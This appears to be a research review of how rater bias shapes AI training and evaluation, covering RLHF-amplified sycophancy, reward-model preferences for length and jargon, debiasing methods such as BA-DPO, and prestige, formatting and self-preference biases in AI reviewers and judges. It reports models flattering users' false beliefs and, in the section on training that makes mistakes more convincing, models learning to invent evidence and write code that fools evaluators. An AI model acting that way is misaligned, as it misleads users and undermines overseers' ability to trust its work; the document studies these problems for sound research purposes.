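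Training amplifies real quality in the same way. If the plain answer were better by 0.5 units of reward, the trained model would choose it over the flattering one by about 400 to 1, despite the raters' bias. But if it were better by only 0.1, so that an unbiased rater would choose it 52.5% of the time, the model would choose the flattering answer by 7.5 to 1. Bias therefore does the most harm when two answers are close in quality, or when raters can't see the difference between them. The result also depends on how often the model flattered before training. A model that did so once in 1,000 answers would still do so only about 5% of the time afterwards.

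Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this mechanism in general and tested it on public reward models. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers received a higher average reward than the correcting ones on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

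They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on questions where the reward model had favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. Stronger optimisation is therefore harmful only if the reward favours the wrong answer.

### How much raters favour agreement

The 55% in the example is realistic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a regression estimated how each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although truthfulness also made an answer more likely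 to be chosen. The largest effects changed an answer's chance of being chosen by about 6 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues also used 266 misconceptions to test the reward model with which Anthropic had trained Claude 2. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. But the comparison favoured the persuasive answers, which were the best of 4,096 attempts, while the brief corrections gave no explanation. The reward model usually gave higher scores to corrections that explained the mistake, though on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less often when the misconceptions were harder.

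Optimising answers against this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. The language model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so raters' preferences were probably not the only cause.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recently revisited the question. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, so they also recorded whether each claim by the user deserved agreement, which most earlier studies had not done. An AI grader made these judgements and rated how agreeable each answer was. In a check on 299 examples, its decisions about whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three researchers 92% of the time.

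| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the overall preference for agreement as weak. But when one answer was more agreeable than the other, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets. If that preference had nothing to do with quality, it would be more than enough, by the calculation above, to make a model flatter people.

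The preference for agreement was often related to quality, because it was frequently strongest when the user's claim was correct. When users made false claims about morality or relationships, the results varied by dataset. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3 points in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, which contains ratings from five countries, collected to study differences in values, raters chose the less agreeable answer more often, by 2 points. Preference for agreement therefore seems to depend on who the raters are and what they are asked to do. Even when raters reward agreement for good reasons, a model trained on their ratings may learn to agree in general.

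Another difference is that ChatGPT's users rate answers to their own questions, while Sharma's crowdworkers judged answers to someone else's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people reward agreement more when they asked the question themselves, because they hold the mistaken belief that the answer confirms. They have not tested this, but if they are right, thumbs ratings from ChatGPT's users would be especially prone to the bias.

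### Training that makes mistakes more convincing

Training on human approval can also make errors harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. They tried two reward models for question answering, one built from human judgements on similar tasks and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, roughly how student evaluators had checked programs in a pilot study.

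The evaluators then judged answers written before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

| Task and source of reward | Change in how often evaluators approved | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
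| Questions, judgements on similar tasks | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | not given here | 18.3 points higher |

The models barely became more accurate. Instead, the question-answering model learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When the reward model was built from judgements on similar tasks, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers after training, which is worse than guessing.

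The time limit probably explains much of this. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read carefully in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. The models were also small by current standards. Still, many paid raters work under similar time pressure, and they already tend to trust assertive answers. If a developer collects new ratings on the trained model's answers, those ratings may be less accurate than the first set, because training has made the model's mistakes harder to spot.

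### Preferences that raters do not share

Some of the bias in a reward model may not come from raters. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features of answers: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to contain more of it, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, instead of using the original answer, so both carried any side effects of rewriting.

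Three people judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority view. They then compared these verdicts with the scores of four public reward models, all trained on the same preference data.

The reward models preferred the longer version 60% of the time, while people preferred it 34% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 48% and 21%. The reward models also favoured vague answers more than people did. Both the reward models and people preferred structured answers about 90% of the time.

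Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose the sycophantic version only about half the time and reward models chose it slightly less often, so the reward models did not add a preference for flattery, despite the paper's title. The general-purpose language models used as judges chose it more often than people did, between 75% and 85% of the time.

The data used to train a reward model record which answer won but not why. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters preferred that answer 54% of the time. Perhaps they liked the expertise that often comes with technical terms, and the reward models learned to score the terms themselves highly. The rewritten pairs separate the two, because one version has more jargon but no more expertise. But the people who judged these pairs were not the raters whose choices trained the reward models, so part of the difference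 may come from using different raters.

The human judgements were also noisy. The reported agreement rate suggests that all three people agreed on only about a fifth of the sycophancy pairs. The most quoted result, that the models disagreed with the human majority on 39% of pairs, is therefore hard to interpret, because another three people would often have disagreed with that majority too. The average preferences for length and jargon are more reliable, because errors on individual pairs partly cancel out.

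Developers can also introduce bias when they write instructions for an AI that scores answers during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small model on the judge's scores. Telling the judge to emphasise these values led to 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement from the model than telling it to play them down.

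### Penalties and counterexamples

A developer who can identify the unwanted feature can subtract a penalty from the reward for answers that have it. In the worked example, taking 0.20 from the flattering answer would restore even odds. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest such penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs changes the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible. They didn't test it, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

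Such a penalty requires a program that reliably detects agreement, even when an answer only hints at it. The penalty must apply only when the user is wrong, or it would punish the model for confirming correct beliefs. If the program makes predictable mistakes, training may teach the model to exploit them.

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected the reward models with counterexamples. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, added the feature to the losing answer and kept the original verdict. This gave the reward models examples in which jargon, for instance, belonged to the worse answer. After this extra training, the rate at which the models' preferences differed from people's fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 points for vagueness, and the models' overall performance on a standard benchmark hardly changed.

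The other changes were small enough to be due to chance, with disagreement falling by 3 points for length and rising by 4 to 5 points for sycophancy and structure. Counterexamples always weaken the reward model's preference for a feature, which makes little sense when that preference is no stronger than people's. The researchers did not train a language model with the corrected reward models, so we don't know how much its answers would have improved.

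### Estimating the raters' bias during training

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, propose estimating the bias from the ratings themselves. Their method extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without building a separate reward model. DPO treats an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since training began. BA-DPO adds a term for bias:

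*log-odds that a rater prefers A to B = A's reward − B's reward + (θ × difference in the feature)*

The feature might be a Markdown layout, and the difference is 1 if only A has it, −1 if only B has it and 0 otherwise. The number θ measures how strongly the rater favours the feature. This resembles style control on Chatbot Arena, but the correction happens during training.

Training adjusts the language model and θ together to maximise the probability of the recorded choices. The model learns less when a rater chooses the answer with the favoured feature, because θ accounts for part of that choice, and more when the rater chooses the other answer despite the bias. The method can use one θ for everyone, or an average plus an adjustment for each rater. Both versions produced almost the same model, because a model has no information about who will rate its answer and so can learn only the bias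 that raters share.

Ferrara and colleagues first planted a bias so that they would know how much to remove. They signed each answer with a first name that suggested a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators who on average favoured certain names. The starting model signed with women's names about half the time. After ordinary DPO, it did so 96% of the time. BA-DPO brought this down to 55% in a small model and 49% in a larger one. Across gender and race, it removed between 81% and 95% of the shift that DPO had caused. The test favoured BA-DPO, because the simulated annotators chose answers by the equation that BA-DPO assumes.

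They then used MultiPref, which contains 30,847 judgements by 227 real annotators, and treated length as the unwanted feature. The table compares BA-DPO with two methods designed to correct for length, R-DPO and SamPO. The "reliance on length" columns show how much more accurately the trained model predicts raters' choices when two answers differ greatly in length than when they don't. A value near zero suggests the model no longer relies on length.

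| Training | Answer length in tokens, small model | Reliance on length, small model | Answer length in tokens, larger model | Reliance on length, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 | | 310 | |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| BA-DPO, one θ | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length. R-DPO removed more, but Ferrara and colleagues argue that it overcorrected, because the model began to favour shorter answers than raters did. They had already weakened R-DPO's penalty. At its published strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens and the model used Markdown more often than under DPO, as if formatting had replaced length as a way to please raters.

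BA-DPO can have a similar problem, since it corrects only the features that developers specify. When the researchers specified just one of the two planted biases, the method removed only part of that bias and left the other in place. A program must also be able to recognise the feature in the answer. This is easy for length but harder for sycophancy, which depends on whether the user was right. Ferrara and colleagues did not test the method on flattery.

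Like style control, BA-DPO can't determine from the ratings whether a preference that all raters share is a bias or a response to real quality. By comparing raters who judged the same pairs, it can estimate that one favours length more than another, but not how biased they are on average.

Someone therefore has to choose how common the feature should be. By default, BA-DPO keeps it about as common as in the starting model, but developers can set a different target. An even split is an obvious target for names in a signature, but length has no obvious target. For flattery, the default would preserve any sycophancy the model had already learned.

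Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the average bias from a small set of ratings by people known to be unbiased, though such people may be hard to find. An experiment like the one with padded peer reviews could measure the bias toward length. To measure the bias toward flattery, researchers could add compliments to an answer without changing its advice. Bharadwaj and colleagues did something similar and found no clear preference, but with 85 usable pairs they could not rule out the 55% in the example. Their raters also read answers to other people's questions, so the next experiment should ask users to rate answers to their own questions.

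## AI reviewers and judges as a substitute for human raters

A journal or developer might hope to avoid human bias by having a language model do the rating, since models, unlike human reviewers, don't hurry, get tired or have careers to protect. There is growing evidence that AI reviews are useful, but the scores they give can still be biased.

### AI reviews against well-paid experts

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 papers. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors submit them to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers twice, once with only the human reviewers' guidelines and once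 with a prompt written for the task and web search.

Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors judged ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. If each editor judged all ten pairs, that is 26 of 30 judgements, with a 95% interval from about 70% to 95%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the editors read the same ten pairs. The judges were not told which reviews were AI-written, but the editors may have recognised the AI's style.

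Length or polish might explain part of the result. King and Worthington knew that AI judges can prefer AI prose, so they also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and they report that the AI still won in every analysis. Rewriting controls for polish, but it controls for length only if the rewritten reviews are as long as the AI's. In the NeurIPS experiment, padding alone raised a peer review's score by about three quarters of a standard deviation. King and Worthington also found that the AI reviews had about a third of the human reviews' rate of incorrect claims, which neither length nor polish easily explains.

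Musgrave argues in *The Machine Starts* that King and Worthington's paper claims more than it shows. He had an AI review the paper using their prompt, and it produced a generally critical "major revision" report.

Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study they cite, at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria. The studies used different models and measured different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

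In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours checking 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. Criticisms from two AI reviewers also overlapped more than those from two humans (21.0% against 3.1%), so a panel of AI reviewers would offer less varied criticism than a human panel of the same size.

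AI reviewers are already very good at finding planted errors. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports on 15 models that reviewed the same flawed medical papers as the 607 human reviewers mentioned earlier. The human reviewers found 27% of the errors, Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%, and the weakest model found more than half. The computer scientist Nihar Shah called the comparison a little unfair, because a person may stop after finding one good reason to reject a paper, but a model keeps looking.

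According to King and Worthington, the largest use of AI reviews so far was at the AAAI-26 conference. The organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers sent for full review. Readers can see from the label which review to treat with caution, and they still have the human reviews if the AI's is wrong.

None of these results shows that AI raters are less biased than human raters. In King and Worthington's experiment, human and AI reviewers saw papers without authors' names and wrote comments to help authors revise, so the experiment couldn't show whether the AI would have scored a paper higher if it carried a famous author's name.

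### A famous author in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues, who found signs of a small reputation effect among human reviewers at ICLR, tested AI raters more directly by having five models rate 600 ICLR 2026 submissions. Each model rated each paper once with no author given and once with each of three author descriptions, ranging from "a less established researcher with limited prior publications" to a senior researcher with over 100,000 citations. For every model except GPT-5.6 Sol, the average rating rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a 0-to-10 scale from the least to the most reputable author.

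The average gap was 0.32 points whether the models saw the abstract and introduction or the whole main text, although a rater who uses reputation as evidence should rely on it less after reading more of the paper.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error for the simulation and report the average gap for the same default set-up as 0.32 in one place and 0.18 in another. The prompt also stated the author's reputation outright, whereas a real submission would show a name, which the model might not recognise.

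A half-point change is more significant in these models' ratings than in human ratings, because the models used less of the scale. Papers that human reviewers rated 2.7 on average received between 4.3 and 5.6 from the models, and papers that humans rated 6.4 received between 5.7 and 6.5. The gap between weak and strong papers therefore shrank from 3.7 points to roughly one. Reputation raised Claude Opus 5's ratings by 0.5 points, which could offset a large part of a real difference in quality.

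Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, identified authors by name and university instead of describing them. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, ten papers from the journal *PNAS* and credited them to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two much less prestigious public universities nearby. The names suggested different genders and races. The model acted as an editor and as a reviewer, and produced 402,500 responses.

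Affiliation with a less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. It also raised the share of "reject" recommendations from 6.7% to 7.2%, an increase that was only just statistically significant. Gender and race changed scores by no more than 0.3% on average. However, women did worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford.

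Howell and colleagues give more prominence to their finding that adding any author's identity lowered the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points. They interpret this as an effect of status, but the drop was much larger than the difference between universities, so authors at less prestigious universities must also have done better than anonymous authors. The comparison also relies on only 500 anonymous responses for each question, compared with 80,000 with names. Unless the rejections were concentrated in a few papers, chance could produce a gap that large.

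The prestige effects are small, but the ten papers had already passed peer review at a leading journal, and a 1% change in score would matter more for papers near the acceptance threshold. Howell and colleagues also cite an audit of nine models that found a consistent preference for authors at highly ranked institutions, so the bias isn't limited to GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers recommend hiding authors' identities from the model. This is easier to enforce than with people, because a model without internet access has only the text it is given. But removing the names isn't always enough. After the researchers removed them from the ten papers, GPT-4o-mini still identified who wrote six of them, probably because earlier versions or news reports were in its training data. They had to reword titles and abstracts until the model could no longer do this.

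### Formatting, length and model names

AI judges of chatbot answers respond to some of the same cues as human voters, but not always to the same degree. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had five models from 2024 and 2025 compare pairs of answers. Some pairs had identical content, with one answer in Markdown and the other in plain prose. In 50 other pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long but with no new facts. In the table, 1 means that a judge always chose the formatted or longer answer, −1 that it never did, and 0 that it had no overall preference.

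| Judge | Formatted over plain | Padded over original |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

With 50 pairs, a score of up to about 0.25 in the last column could be due to chance. The data don't establish Soumik's conclusion that Claude prefers concise answers. They do show that judges differ, so a correction designed for one model may not suit another. Each of the five judges chose a complete answer over a truncated one at least 88% of the time.

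To check whether formatting simply makes answers easier to read, Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the formatted pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the five models chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. The human figure comes from at most 60 judgements, so it could easily be 10 points too high or too low. The models at the top of the range clearly liked formatting more than these two people did, but the model at 73% may not have. Other people may also like formatting more than these two did, since human raters preferred the structured version about 90% of the time in the experiment with rewritten answers described in the previous section.

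*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of how often people and models prefer the longer answer. People and 12 models judged the same 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The models chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time on average, compared with 60.2% for people. In judgements of overall quality, the gap between models and people was 9.1 percentage points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, and almost zero when their lengths were similar.

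The models favoured longer answers more than people did in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu, by 7.5 to 8.9 points, and slightly less than people did in Hindi and Yoruba. Some of this variation may come from the tasks, since the English set included summaries and older models wrote its answers. Only one person judged each pair, so the study can't show how often two people would have disagreed.

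The name attached to a text also affects how AI judges rate it. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* had versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge 30 blog posts that they had written themselves. Claude picked its own posts as the best 60% of the time when they carried its name, but 18% when they carried Gemini's. Across the three judges, false labels shifted votes by up to 50 percentage points, while scores for coherence, informativeness and conciseness moved by no more than 12 points.

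The posts covered only ten topics, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. No one seems to have run a comparable test on human raters.

### Models that prefer their own answers

Hiding names prevents this kind of label effect, but it doesn't stop models from favouring their own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, without names and in random order. The researchers measured self-preference as follows:

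*self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model*

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, that model's self-preference is 4 − 2 = 2. All the judges rank the same answer, so its quality cancels out.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 positions for the smaller of two Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference.

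How often a model prefers its own answer is a misleading measure of bias unless it is compared with how other judges rank that answer. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also tended to put it first, and its self-preference was only 0.97 positions. The larger Qwen model ranked its own answer above only 30.2% of competitors, but the other judges placed its answers even lower.

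When the researchers revealed the names for 200 of the questions, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. The models must therefore be responding mainly to something in the answers, which might be a familiar style or a shared belief. A model that learned the wrong dose of a drug may give that dose as an answer and then approve it as a judge. Ansari and colleagues have not finished collecting doctors' ratings, so their results don't show which judges were right.

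Using a judge from a different company reduces this problem. King and Worthington did this by having GPT-5.5 judge Claude's reviews. But models from different companies make similar mistakes. Mikhailov and colleagues found that the five best judges agreed with one another more than with people (0.46 against 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). When one of them disagreed with the human verdict, another did too 69% of the time. A majority vote of the five did no better than the best single judge.

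Asking an AI judge to explain its verdict doesn't expose these errors either. Mikhailov and colleagues had people read AI judges' explanations and say which answer each one favoured. When a judge's verdict differed from the human one, its explanation still supported the judge's verdict 87% of the time.

### Why agreement with people is weak evidence

As the first section noted, an AI judge that repeats people's errors will score well when developers test it against human ratings. It can score better than a judge that makes no errors.

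Suppose the longer answer is better in half of all pairs, and people choose it in 90% of those pairs. In the other half, the shorter answer is better, but people choose it in only 40% of those pairs. The table compares two imaginary AI judges.

| AI judge | Chooses the better answer | Agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 65% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 50% | 75% |

If people usually choose the longer answer even when it is worse, the judge that ignores quality and picks the longer answer agrees with them more often than the judge that is always right. If people instead chose the better answer 60% of the time when it was shorter, the perfect judge would agree with them more often, and a test based on agreement with people would rank the two judges correctly.

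An AI judge can agree more with human raters without becoming less biased, so higher agreement alone doesn't show that the judge is fairer. Soumik had Claude Sonnet 4 score answers on several criteria, reason step by step and judge each pair in both orders. Its agreement with human ratings rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its preference for Markdown also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73.

For Hindi, AI judges favoured longer answers no more than the human annotators did, but those annotators chose longer answers especially often. The small gap means only that the models and the annotators had similar preferences, and both could have been biased.

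Disagreement isn't proof of bias either. If a model rejects a confident but wrong answer that most people accepted, the model is right.

### A short audit for AI raters

One clear advantage of AI raters is that researchers can easily measure their biases. A human reviewer who receives the same manuscript under two different names will notice, so Huber and colleagues needed more than 500 reviewers to test one paper. An audit of a model that starts each session without memory of the last could have it rate the same paper under every name.

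1. Collect works of the kind the model will rate, including borderline ones. Ask the model who wrote each, and reword or replace any that it recognises.
2. Make versions of each work that differ only in the cue, such as a famous name, an unknown name and no name. To test length, have a person check that the padding adds nothing new.
3. Have the model rate each version several times, in separate sessions and with the same prompt. If it compares two answers, show each pair in both orders.
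4. Subtract one version's average rating from another's for each work, then average these differences over all the works. Base the margin of error on how much the difference varies from work to work.
5. Have people rate some of the same versions, with each person seeing only one version of a work. Without this step, the audit can't show whether the model is more biased than the people it would replace.
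6. Repeat the audit whenever the model or the prompt changes.

Testing many works is better than rating a few of them many times. Suppose the true effect of a famous name varies between papers with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the difference between two single ratings has a further random error of 1 point. Testing ten papers 1,000 times each gives a standard error of about 0.16 points, while testing 200 papers five times each gives about 0.05 with a tenth as many ratings. The 402,500 responses in *Prestige over merit* concern only ten papers, so they provide less evidence about papers in general than their number suggests.

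The audit is cheap enough to repeat. Soumik's most accurate set-up cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison, although comparing whole papers would cost more.

Some biases are easy to reduce once an audit has found them. Organisers can remove names and convert answers to plain text before the model reads them. They can also ask the model to reason step by step, which lowered the preference for Markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4. The preference for longer answers is harder to reduce, and Soumik found no method that reduced it in all the models.

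Self-preference needs a different test, because a model's style and beliefs affect the whole answer and nobody can remove them without changing the text. Organisers can have several models rank the same answers, as Ansari and colleagues did, and leave out each model's rankings of its own work. They still need people to check some answers against reliable sources, in case all the models share the same mistake.
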